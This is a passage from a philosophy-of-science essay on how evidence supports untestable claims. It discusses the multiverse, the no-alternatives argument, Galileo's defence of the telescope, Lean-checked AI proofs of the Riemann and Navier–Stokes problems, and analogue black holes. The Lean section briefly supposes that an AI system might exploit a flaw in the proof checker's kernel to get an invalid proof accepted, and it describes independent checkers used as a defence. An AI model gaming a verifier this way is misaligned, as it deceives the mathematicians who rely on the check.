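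The choice between L and L* can affect what people do, even though people who believe L* expect the same experiences as people who believe L. Yudkowsky's example was a spaceship that leaves to found a colony so far away that its people will never be able to send a message back. Whether the ship is worth building depends on whether the colonists will exist. In *The Strong Occam's Razor*, pressing a button would harm a victim inside a sealed box from which no evidence will ever escape. On one theory, which makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary physics, the victim vanishes the moment the box closes. Anyone who still hesitates to press the button already treats ordinary physics, the simpler theory, as more likely to be true, though the essay expresses uncertainty about what, if anything, this proves.

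### Evidence does not spread to everything attached to a theory

A well-tested theory does not justify believing everything it implies, because people can add unrelated claims to it. Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, gives the example "all swans are white and all lions are brave". This implies that all lions are brave, but observing swans should not make anyone more confident of that.

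*Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) shows how two plausible principles lead to this mistake. The first is that evidence that confirms a theory also confirms the theory with an irrelevant claim tacked on. The second is that evidence that confirms a theory confirms whatever the theory entails. Together, they imply that any evidence that confirms something confirms practically everything. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, keep the first principle and give up the second.

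Suppose a visitor to a lake has a credence of 0.5 that all its swans are white and 0.1 that all lions are brave, and she treats the two claims as independent. Her credence in both together is 0.05. She then sees several white swans, an observation that was certain if all the swans are white and had a probability of 0.25 otherwise. Her credence that all the swans are white rises to 0.8, and her credence in the combined claim rises to 0.08. But her credence that not all the swans are white and all lions are brave falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Her credence that all lions are brave is the sum of 0.08 and 0.02, so it is still 0.1.

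Philosophers still disagree about how strongly she has confirmed the combined claim. Measured by ratio, it gained as much as the claim about swans, since both became 1.6 times as probable. Measured by difference, its probability rose by 0.03, compared with 0.3 for the claim about swans. The usual solution is that the irrelevant claim weakens the confirmation, but *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (2022) objects that this works only for some ways of measuring it. The claim about lions gained no support on any of these measures.

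The evidence did raise the probability that the photon survives, because R denied its survival and also predicted the wrong observations. The evidence had a probability of 0.9 if photons survive and about 0.014 if they do not. Without R, a person who gave L a probability of 0.99 and L* a probability of 0.01 could watch the sky forever and stay at 0.99. So when someone claims that a tested theory supports an untestable consequence, it is worth asking which theories without that consequence have failed a test.

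A consequence of a theory is at least as probable as the theory itself, so a credence of 0.965 in L requires a credence of at least 0.965 in the claim about the photon. That minimum is only as well justified as the credence in the whole theory, including any parts that no observation has tested.

### The multiverse

Physicists have argued for years about a much larger unobservable consequence, the multiverse. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, describes it as a hypothetical region of space and time so vast that it contains many "universes" with different laws of physics. He stresses that nobody has verified it. Its main attraction is that it might explain the cosmological constant, roughly the tendency of empty space to expand, which is about $10^{120}$ times smaller than the natural scale in physicists' theories. Janssen compares this to a dart landing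 a tiny fraction of a centimetre from the exact centre of the board, a fraction with 120 zeros in it.

In 1987, before anyone had measured the cosmological constant, Steven Weinberg calculated how large it could be without preventing galaxies from forming. If it varies from universe to universe, most universes have no galaxies and therefore no observers. Observers should then expect to find a small value, though probably not one far below Weinberg's limit. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which points to a value of about that size.

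In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) argued that a theory must be testable to be scientific, and asked supporters of the multiverse to name an observation that would make them give it up. They objected that supporters could have offered the multiverse as an explanation whatever astronomers observed, since every combination of constants would exist somewhere. They added that the multiverse relies on string theory, an untested proposal that the basic constituents of matter are tiny strings and membranes, and that unimodular gravity, a modified version of Einstein's theory, might explain why the cosmological constant is not huge without any other universes. They accepted that some versions of the multiverse could be refuted, but refuting one would prove nothing about the rest.

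Carroll replied that people should judge the multiverse like any other hypothesis, by its prior probability and by how well it accounts for what they do observe. Like Schlick, he accepted a hypothesis if people could imagine a test of it, even one they could never perform, and the multiverse in general meets that standard. Some versions are partly testable. If other universes formed often enough as bubbles in an expanding space, some would have collided with ours and left circular marks in the microwave background, the faint radiation from the early universe. Cosmologists have searched for such marks and used the results to set limits on these models.

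Carroll's main example was the discovery of 1998. Many physicists had expected to find some principle that makes the cosmological constant exactly zero. The discovery ruled that out and so raised the probability of the remaining explanations, including the multiverse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a physicist in 1997 gave 0.6 to a principle that makes the constant zero, 0.2 to one that makes it small but not zero, 0.1 to the multiverse and 0.1 to some explanation nobody had thought of. Suppose a value like the one astronomers found had a probability of 0 on the first explanation, 0.1 on the second and 0.3 on the multiverse. If the unknown explanation made that value impossible, the physicist's credence in the multiverse would rise from 0.1 to 0.6. If it made the value certain, the credence would rise only to 0.2. We can't tell which figure is closer without knowing what that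 explanation is.

The 0.3 is also doubtful. To calculate it, physicists need to know what fraction of observers would see such a value, and in an infinite multiverse there are many ways to define that fraction. This is the measure problem, which Janssen describes as unsolved. A value of exactly zero for the constant would have counted against Weinberg's argument, so Ellis and Silk were wrong if they meant that no value could. But until physicists agree on a measure, they cannot say how strongly the observed value supports the argument.

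Many physicists became more confident of the multiverse because it seemed to follow from theories they already found attractive, a reason close to Yudkowsky's. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) says that the multiverse is one of the things certain theories predict, not a theory itself, and that observation could in principle falsify those theories. One of them is inflation, the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Inflation accounts very well for the pattern of the microwave background, and *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) says that it is impossible, or at least very difficult, to explain the pattern without also predicting a multiverse.

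The multiverse resembles the photon in this respect, but the link between the evidence and the unobservable consequence is weaker. Carroll notes that inflation produces new regions forever in some models but not in others. If models in which it stops predict the same pattern in our sky, observing that pattern gives no reason to prefer a multiverse over them. For the laws to differ between regions, something like string theory must also be true. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 0.8 to inflation having happened, 0.5 to it never ending if it happened, and 0.4 to the laws varying if it never ends. Her probability for all three is 0.16, and a better map of the microwave background would mostly raise the first number.

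*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects a separate objection, that the fact that the universe permits life can't support a multiverse because everyone knew it before anybody made the argument. According to this objection, a fact we already know is certain on every hypothesis, so it can't favour one of them. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Cory Juhl, our existence is excellent evidence that no asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, even though we knew we existed before we thought of the question. Carroll makes a similar point about Einstein, who rightly became more confident in general relativity when he found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

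The evidence may still not show which multiverse to believe in. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that if life is rare, its existence favours theories that give it many chances to arise. The paper mainly concerns Hugh Everett's "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, which gets its extra worlds by taking an already successful theory at face value. But it accepts that an infinite space, a universe that repeats in cycles or a cosmological multiverse could get similar support.

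Sandora (2025) tries to do what Ellis and Silk asked. In *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, he calculates how likely observers would be to find our constants under various assumptions about physics and about what life needs. He finds that the multiverse fits badly with some theories of dark matter and of how life began, among other things. Future experiments, he says, could therefore confirm the multiverse or rule it out. They could certainly change its probability. But if they showed that one of those theories was true, physicists could reject the assumptions about habitability rather than the multiverse, as Duhem would have pointed out.

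Carroll thought that credence in the multiverse might still be somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 a century from now. That seems a fair estimate of how much confidence indirect evidence can justify, and it is far below the confidence people can have in the photon. Ellis and Silk wanted journals to consider moving such work out of physics and into categories such as mathematical cosmology, but reclassifying it would not change the probability that other universes exist.

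### When nobody can find a rival theory

The multiverse example depended heavily on the chance that nobody has thought of the right explanation. Defenders of string theory often say that this chance is small for their theory, because physicists have searched hard for an alternative and failed to find one. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) tried to show that such a failure is evidence for the theory, even when nobody can test its predictions.

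Their argument depends on how many rivals a theory has, including any that nobody has found. A rival has to meet the same theoretical requirements as the theory, fit the same data and make different predictions. If there are few rivals, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the existing theory is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. A failed search therefore suggests that there are few rivals, which suggests that the theory is empirically adequate.

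In symbols, let $T$ mean that the theory is adequate and $F$ that scientists have looked for a rival and found none. Let $y_i$ be the probability that there are $i$ rivals and $d_j$ the probability that the problem has difficulty $j$. Let $t_i$ be the probability of $T$ if there are $i$ rivals, and $f_{ij}$ the probability of $F$ if there are $i$ rivals and the difficulty is $j$. Dawid and colleagues assume that the difficulty is independent of the number of rivals, and that $F$ bears on $T$ only through that number. It follows that

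$$P(T \wedge F) - P(T)\,P(F) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k,j} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj})$$

They also assume that extra rivals never make $T$ or $F$ more likely. The two brackets then never have opposite signs, so no term in the sum is negative. If at least one term is positive, the failed search confirms the theory. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

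The theorem does not determine how much the failure confirms the theory, and the amount can be very small. Suppose the theory has no rivals with probability 0.2 and nine rivals with probability 0.8. With no rivals it is certainly adequate, and with nine it has one chance in ten, so the prior credence in it is 0.28. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If nine rivals exist, a search for them fails 10% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. A failed search then raises the credence in the theory from 0.28 to 0.40, but it raises the credence that the problem is hard from 0.50 to about 0.77. Dawid and colleagues concede that this can happen and that it weakens the argument.

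If scientists already know that the problem is easy, the same failure to find a rival raises the credence in the theory to 0.74, but if they know that it is hard, the credence reaches only 0.30. String theory looks much more like the hard case, because unifying gravity with the other forces is very difficult and no experiment is available to guide anyone towards a rival. Ellis and Silk wrote of possible rivals, "We may not have found them yet." They added that gravity might not need unifying with the other forces at all. In that case even a theory with no rivals could be wrong, and the example should not have treated such a theory as certain.

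Philosophers have also questioned the assumptions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, examined the assumption that difficulty and the number of rivals are independent, and proved a more general version of the theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015) argued that the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who does not already accept this kind of confirmation. Tushar Menon argued that the argument matters only if people choose implausible priors for the number of rivals. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a field that has been successful.

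The strength of the argument depends largely on a field's record. Dawid and colleagues suggest that if similar theories have repeatedly passed their tests, those theories probably had few rivals, and a new one may have few too. Their best case is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists trusted it for decades partly because they could find no alternative, and in 2012 experimenters at CERN found the Higgs particle. Ellis and Silk name failures, such as a once-popular theory unifying three of the four forces, which experiments ruled out. A fair record must count both successes and failures, including theories that people once held confidently and have since forgotten.

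An idea's past successes may also support only part of it. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) raises this objection to naturalness, roughly the expectation that the constants in a good theory should not need delicate adjustment. Naturalness has had real successes, but the paper argues that they support only the part of the idea that physicists could already justify in other ways, not the part in dispute. Citing them for the disputed part repeats the mistake about the swans and the lions.

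Even if the argument worked perfectly, it would not help physicists decide whether the photon is there. Dawid and colleagues count two theories that make the same predictions as one theory, since otherwise anybody could invent endless rivals by adding details that make no observable difference. L and L* make the same predictions, so they count as one theory. If physicists showed that this theory had no rivals, they would still have only the prior as a basis for judging whether the photon is there.

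## When to trust an instrument or method beyond the point where it can be checked

In January 1610 Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter, saw points of light beside it that nobody had seen with the naked eye, and concluded that they were moons. His critics could answer that the lenses had produced them, and nobody could go to Jupiter to check. People who use telescope observations as evidence for a law about light assume that telescopes show what is there, but somebody had to establish that first. The same problem arises whenever people use a method past its limit of checking, the point beyond which they cannot compare its results with an independent answer.

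### How Galileo defended the telescope

Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, follows the philosopher Philip Kitcher in describing how Galileo defended the telescope. Galileo started with things people could inspect for themselves, such as a distant building. Anyone could note some detail through the telescope and then walk closer to see whether it was there. After a few such trials in Italy, nobody worried that the telescope might fail in London or Amsterdam. But people did worry that it might fail on the sky, because the followers of Aristotle held that the heavens were made of a different substance and never changed.

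Galileo weakened this doubt in two ways. First, eyesight varies, so there is no sharp line between what people can and cannot see unaided. Most people can make out six or seven stars in the Pleiades, for example, and people with very good eyes can see a few more. Ordinary observers could see those extra stars through the telescope, so the sharp-eyed could confirm that it was right about at least some things in the sky. Second, he collected examples of change in the heavens, which made them seem more like the Earth. He also gave telescopes to other people, whose observations agreed more and more closely.

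The critics also had some evidence. In April 1610 Martin Horky, a young scholar in Bologna, wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly things but gave false images of the sky, where it made some stars look double. Horky was wrong about Jupiter's moons, but early telescopes did produce false images. Galileo took Saturn for three bodies close together, and Christiaan Huygens didn't work out that the planet has a ring until the 1650s. Trials on buildings and stars could therefore justify trusting the telescope about points of light near Jupiter, but not about every shape it showed.

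### The general argument

In *Real Realism* (2001), Kitcher drew a general argument from this history, which he called the Galilean strategy. His opponents argued that we should rely on a method only where we can check it independently. Since we can check it only on things we can observe, they concluded that we should stay agnostic about what it shows of anything else. Kitcher agreed that we can validate a method only by its results about observable things, but he denied that it is reliable only about those things, just as trials of the telescope in Venice showed more than that it works in Venice.

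Magnus sets out the argument as two premises and adds a third:

1. The method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between what people can check independently and what they cannot.
2. The reasons people currently have for thinking that the boundary affects the method's reliability are mistaken.
3. There is a significant positive reason to think that the method's success on checkable matters carries over to the others.

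If all three premises are true, we should trust the method beyond the boundary. Magnus added the third because a sceptic can fairly ask for more than a lack of known problems. Kitcher had compared the difference between Earth and sky to that between Venice and London, but Magnus pointed out that people had positive reasons to think optics worked the same way in both cities.

The addition matters because a microscope that works at every size would pass the same tests as one that produces false images below the smallest size anyone has checked. With the photon at the horizon, we could choose between two such hypotheses only by their simplicity, but here we can also look at how the microscope works. Magnus notes that it is the same object whether someone uses it to read the date on a penny or to look at a single-celled paramecium. Even when the lenses differ, they may be made of the same glass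 and ground in the same way.

Knowing how an instrument works can also show where to stop trusting it. In the 1870s the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out that an ordinary light microscope cannot separate details much closer together than half the wavelength of light, about 200 nanometres. That gives us good reason not to extend our trust in the microscope to details smaller than this.

### Van Fraassen's tree

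Bas van Fraassen, who holds that scientists can use theories about electrons without believing in electrons, is also agnostic about what microscopes show. Magnus quotes his comparison of a microscope image with a tree's reflection in water. We are justified in calling the reflection a picture of the tree because we can look at both and see how their positions relate to each other and to ours. Nobody can see a paramecium without a microscope, so anyone who calls the image a picture of one is assuming that a similar relation holds.

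Van Fraassen does not think this assumption is irrational. Believing in paramecia risks an error, while staying agnostic risks missing a truth, and he thinks reason permits either choice. His critics therefore have to show that agnosticism is a mistake, which is harder than showing that belief is reasonable.

Their best reply comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described the tiny metal grids that people use to find their place on a microscope slide. Manufacturers draw a grid large enough to see, shrink it photographically and reproduce it in metal. Magnus imagines a series of such grids, from one anyone can see, to one only sharp-eyed people can see, to one nobody can see unaided. If the microscope shows the expected pattern on every grid, it is right about both the objects we can see unaided and those we can't. Van Fraassen could object that this assumes the shrinking process still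 works at sizes nobody can see. But if it didn't, the microscope would have to be wrong in a way that exactly hid the failure.

The same argument applies to the electron microscope. It and the light microscope both show the larger features of a specimen, so people can compare their images down to the smallest details that the light microscope can separate. If the images agree, and there is no reason to expect the electron microscope to fail just below that size, its finer images deserve trust too. Van Fraassen said he would not much mind if people rejected his agnosticism about the light microscope, provided they accepted it about the electron microscope. That position is hard to defend, because someone who trusts the light microscope has lost the main reason for distrusting the electron microscope.

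However, the case gets weaker with each step. Suppose five instruments each depend on the one before, and at every step we are 98% confident that the new instrument works if the previous one does. We can then be only about 90% confident in the whole chain. An electron microscope also differs from a light microscope in important ways, since it uses electrons and biologists usually have to treat cells with chemicals first. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw folded structures inside bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them. The structures were too small to check with a light microscope. Most biologists later concluded that the chemical treatment had produced them, partly because they were generally missing from cells prepared by rapid freezing. This second way of preparing cells revealed a mistake that comparing the two microscopes on larger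 structures could not have.

### From a theory's success to its truth

Kitcher tried to use the same argument to justify a different method, inferring from a theory's success that it is true. For example, a plumber may work out from damp patches where a hidden pipe has cracked, then open the wall to check. Kitcher suggested that when people can later check such theories, the successful ones usually turn out to be true. If so, he argued, the same should hold for successful theories about things nobody can see.

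He set a strict standard for success. The theory must succeed at both prediction and intervention, across many applications that require fine distinctions, in tasks that small errors would ruin, and without relying on errors that happen to cancel out. Otherwise false beliefs could easily meet the standard. Magnus's example is a smoker who quits because she believes evil aliens will smite her if she lights up again.

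Magnus accepts the argument for instruments but rejects extending it to theories, because he finds no positive reason to think that the success carries over. A microscope is the same object whether or not we can check what it shows, whereas successful theories "are not made of anything at all". We have no reason to expect a theory about pipes and a theory about light to be equally likely to be true just because both work.

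History gives a reason to expect the opposite. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light made very successful predictions, but it included an ether, a substance filling all space that was supposed to carry the waves. Physicists now think there is no such thing. Kitcher called the ether an "idle wheel", since Fresnel could have made his predictions without it. This is easy to see only in hindsight. Stanford (2003) points out in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that nineteenth-century physicists considered whether light could travel without a mechanical medium and explicitly denied that it could. We may be just as wrong about which parts of our own theories are needed for their successful predictions.

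### Explanations nobody has thought of

Successful past theories contradict present theories and one another. At most one theory in each contradictory set can be true, so Stanford argues that success is not a reliable sign of truth, whichever theory is right. His later work suggests that the failures occur because scientists often accept a theory by ruling out every rival they can think of, which works only if they have thought of the true theory.

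Egg, in *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, compares ruling out rival explanations with finding out who took the last beer from the fridge. If only three people can open the fridge, one of them didn't take the beer and another dislikes beer, then the third took it. In science, nobody has a complete list of the possible explanations. Pierre Duhem made this point about light. His contemporaries thought it must be either a swarm of particles or a wave in a medium, and he asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists now think it is neither.

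Stanford's objection therefore concerns beliefs that people reach by elimination, whether or not those beliefs are about observable things. It also weakens the claim that a failed search for rivals supports a theory like string theory, because scientists have so often failed to think of important rivals.

Egg uses the neutrino to argue that this problem is limited. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle in 1930 because some energy seemed to disappear when certain atoms decayed. By the late 1940s physicists generally accepted it because it was useful in a successful theory, which is roughly how their predecessors had come to accept the ether. In the 1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan looked for the neutron and positron produced when a neutrino hits a proton, which cause two successive signals in a detector. They investigated other possible causes of each signal and ruled them out. Egg argues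 that this was more like the beer example than the question of the nature of light, because Reines and Cowan were choosing between concrete causes of a signal in a particular machine.

Stanford had anticipated this reply, noting that chemists once gave phlogiston a direct causal role in burning, although it does not exist. Egg answers that phlogiston and similar failures probably never had as strong a role as the neutrino, which triggered events that would not otherwise have occurred, but he admits that he has not analysed those cases in detail. He also accepts that his argument may show only that something produces the signals, not what it is. Similarly, Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts the Galilean strategy as a reason to believe that unobservable things exist, but not as a reason to think that our theories describe them even approximately.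 Galileo's view of Saturn fits this position, since there was something on either side of the planet, but it was not a pair of separate bodies.

### Strong support without certainty

The philosopher John Norton thinks there is no general verdict of the kind both sides have looked for. In a draft chapter, *Small-r realism* (2026), he argues that experience can support claims about the unobserved very strongly but never make them certain. The strength of the support depends on the evidence in each case. For example, he considers the expansion of the universe from a big bang very well supported, but every theory of quantum gravity speculative.

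Norton compares accepting well-supported scientific claims with expecting to survive the day. An average American aged 20 can expect to live another 20,319 days. If she concludes each morning that today will not be her last, she will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Each conclusion is reasonable, including the wrong one. If scientists accept many strongly supported claims, we should likewise expect a few to be false, without concluding that the evidence for all of them is worthless. Norton objects that people who argue from past failures discount the evidence for every present science without examining any of it.

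He is right that the failure of the ether is not in itself a reason to doubt a particular measurement of the neutrino. But the 20-year-old can rely on records of millions of completed lives, and nobody has comparable records for theories about the unseen. Stanford's list of failures is a crude substitute for them. It should lower our confidence most where scientists reached a theory by elimination, and least where several instruments that work in different ways agree.

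### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Checking in mathematics is limited too, by how much people can read and follow. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

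Many mathematicians now use a programming language called Lean to check proofs. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. In autumn 2026, AI developers used Lean to support claims about two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The first claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that these equations can develop a singularity, where the fluid's velocity becomes infinite, in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians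 believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean version also passed checkers that community members had built.

The second was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code containing a proof he found with the company's Claude model. The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English.

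The Clay Institute has accepted neither proof. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize and that no human yet fully understood his proof.

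### Applying the three premises to Lean

People have compared Lean's results with proofs they could check in other ways. Mathematicians have studied Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades, since its publication in 1995. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude turned it into 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days, so Lean has handled a familiar result at nearly the length of the Riemann proof. People have also used Lean on a proof at the edge of what a person can check. Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) describes how Lean users confirmed a proof so complicated that Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was not certain he had got it right.

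These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a program that accepted everything would have accepted these proofs too. We also need to know that Lean rejects bad proofs. It does so constantly, which is why people find it hard to use, but Xataka notes that its kernel has occasionally made mistakes.

Human referees get tired, but Lean's kernel applies the same rules to the last line of a proof as to the first, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read. Still, a longer proof has more chances to trigger a bug, and an AI system that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept might find a flaw that no mathematician would have stumbled on.

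Members of the Lean community exported the Riemann proof to a file that could not run malicious code, and tested it with several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

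Agreement among checkers is less reassuring if they could share a flaw. Suppose each of three checkers has a one in a thousand chance of accepting the proof if it is invalid. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is a one in 100,000 chance that they share a flaw that makes them accept it, the chance that all three accept it rises to about one in 100,000. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance, but adding one built on different principles might.

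We have a better positive reason to trust Lean on long proofs than to trust a microscope on small objects. If each step in a proof preserves truth, so does the whole sequence, however long. Stanford's objection has little force here either, because checking a proof with Lean's kernel does not involve picking the best explanation from a list that might be incomplete. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the Riemann proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Andrew Sutherland, who ran checks on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero".

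### What people still have to check

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean.

| Question | What could go wrong | What people did for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It differs from the problem mathematicians care about | Specialists vetted the statement in Mathlib |
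| Does the code compile? | Errors leave part of the proof unchecked | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | The author has changed the statement or added an assumption | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several separately written checkers tested the exported file |

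Programs can do most of this work, but only people can decide whether the formal statement says what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case, because the statement is short and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal version in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

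$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \neq 1, \quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. The line is easy to read, but its meaning depends on how $\zeta$ is defined. If somebody had mistakenly defined $\zeta(s)$ as 1 for every $s$, the statement would be trivially true because the function would never be zero, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions as well as the statement, which is still far less work than reading 17 million lines.

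People can also disagree about what the original question was, as they have over the Navier–Stokes result. The Clay Institute wrote the problem as four statements, labelled A to D, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. These allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so proving them does not necessarily settle whether a fluid can break down without one. Superinteressante reported in October that mathematicians were still discussing whether the proof answers the original question. Lean cannot determine whether it does. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced another solution, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

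Even a correct proof of the right statement may not hold for real fluids. Norton's example is the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a fluid as continuous. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations describe only their average behaviour. A proof that velocity becomes infinite in the equations is not evidence that water will ever move infinitely fast.

### Results without a formal proof

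Lean checks only what is in the code, so a written paper that a company releases with a Lean proof may still contain mistakes. The certificate for the Riemann proof also covers a limited set of claims. The joint statement certifies the classical hypothesis, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the checks extended to a generalised version for a family of related functions, but not to wider families.

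Many other AI results have no formal proof. Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October claiming solutions to open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned those without them could contain errors.

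The Galilean argument for trusting the AI system's remaining manuscripts, that so many of its other proofs passed, is much weaker than the one for trusting Lean. Manuscripts without a formal proof may differ from the others in ways that matter. Somebody may have tried to formalise an argument and found a gap, or the argument may belong to a field where Lean had few definitions to build on, as Mehta reports was true of algebraic geometry until recently. The system may also make more mistakes in such fields. There is also no general reason, like the one for Lean, to expect an AI system that writes one valid proof to write another. Mathematicians could get better evidence by formalising a random sample of the remaining manuscripts. Until they do, they have to judge each manuscript by reading it.

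## What experiments on stand-ins can show

When people cannot experiment on the thing they want to know about, they often experiment on a stand-in, something similar that they can test. Engineers put a model wing in a wind tunnel, and geophysicists squeeze iron between diamonds and heat it with lasers to learn about the iron in the Earth's core.

*What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) defines two ways such an experiment can succeed. It is internally valid if it shows something true about the system in the laboratory, and externally valid if experimenters can also use it to learn about the systems that interest them.

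Experimenters can sometimes check external validity later. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that meperidine made the tails of mice curve into an S. Morphine has the same effect, so he suspected that meperidine would also relieve pain. Doctors eventually gave it to patients, and it relieved their pain. But if nobody can ever examine the target, experimenters have to argue for external validity without such a check. Philosophers have studied that problem most closely in the case of black holes.

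### A black hole for sound

In 1974 Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off faint radiation with the spectrum of a warm object. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. The microwave background is far warmer and would drown out the signal, probably even for future telescopes.

Hawking's calculation also has a gap, known as the trans-Planckian problem. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) explain in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that the radiation's wavelength shrinks without limit as it is traced back towards the horizon. The prediction therefore depends on applying present theories at wavelengths so short that physicists expect those theories to fail.

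The physicist William Unruh found a stand-in. In a 1972 seminar he had compared light falling into a black hole to a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. Once the water is falling faster than sound travels through it, the scream cannot get back upstream. In 1981 he showed that sound in such a flow obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking used for light. Repeating Hawking's calculation for sound gives a temperature $T$ at the point where the flow reaches the speed of sound:

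$$k_B T = \frac{\hbar}{2\pi}\left(\frac{dv}{dx}-\frac{dc}{dx}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the flow, $c$ is the speed of sound, and $\hbar$ and $k_B$ are constants of nature. The more abruptly the flow becomes faster than sound, the higher the temperature.

Unruh's fluid has a version of the trans-Planckian problem too. His equations treat the fluid as continuous, so they fail at the scale of atoms. But physicists understand atoms and can do the experiment, so they can test whether a calculation like Hawking's gives the right answer even though its equations fail at short distances.

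### Steinhauer's measurements

Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion in Israel, built such a system from a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single wave. In *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement in an analogue black hole* (2015), he reported that it emitted Hawking radiation as sound. *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016) examined his published evidence and methods and raised "severe doubts" about the claim.

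Steinhauer's group improved the apparatus and tried again. In *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature in an analogue black hole*, Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) describe a condensate of 8,000 rubidium atoms flowing over a step made with a laser. Before the step, the gas moved at 0.23 millimetres a second, slower than its speed of sound of 0.52. After the step, it moved at 0.90, faster than its speed of sound of 0.31, so sound there could not travel back upstream.

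The group detected the radiation indirectly, by comparing density ripples on the two sides of the horizon over 7,400 runs. In Hawking's theory, particles appear in pairs, one on each side. Nobody outside a real black hole could observe both, but an experimenter can photograph the whole gas. The group had used the flow to predict a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and the correlations between the ripples matched the spectrum for that temperature very well, with no adjustable numbers in the comparison.

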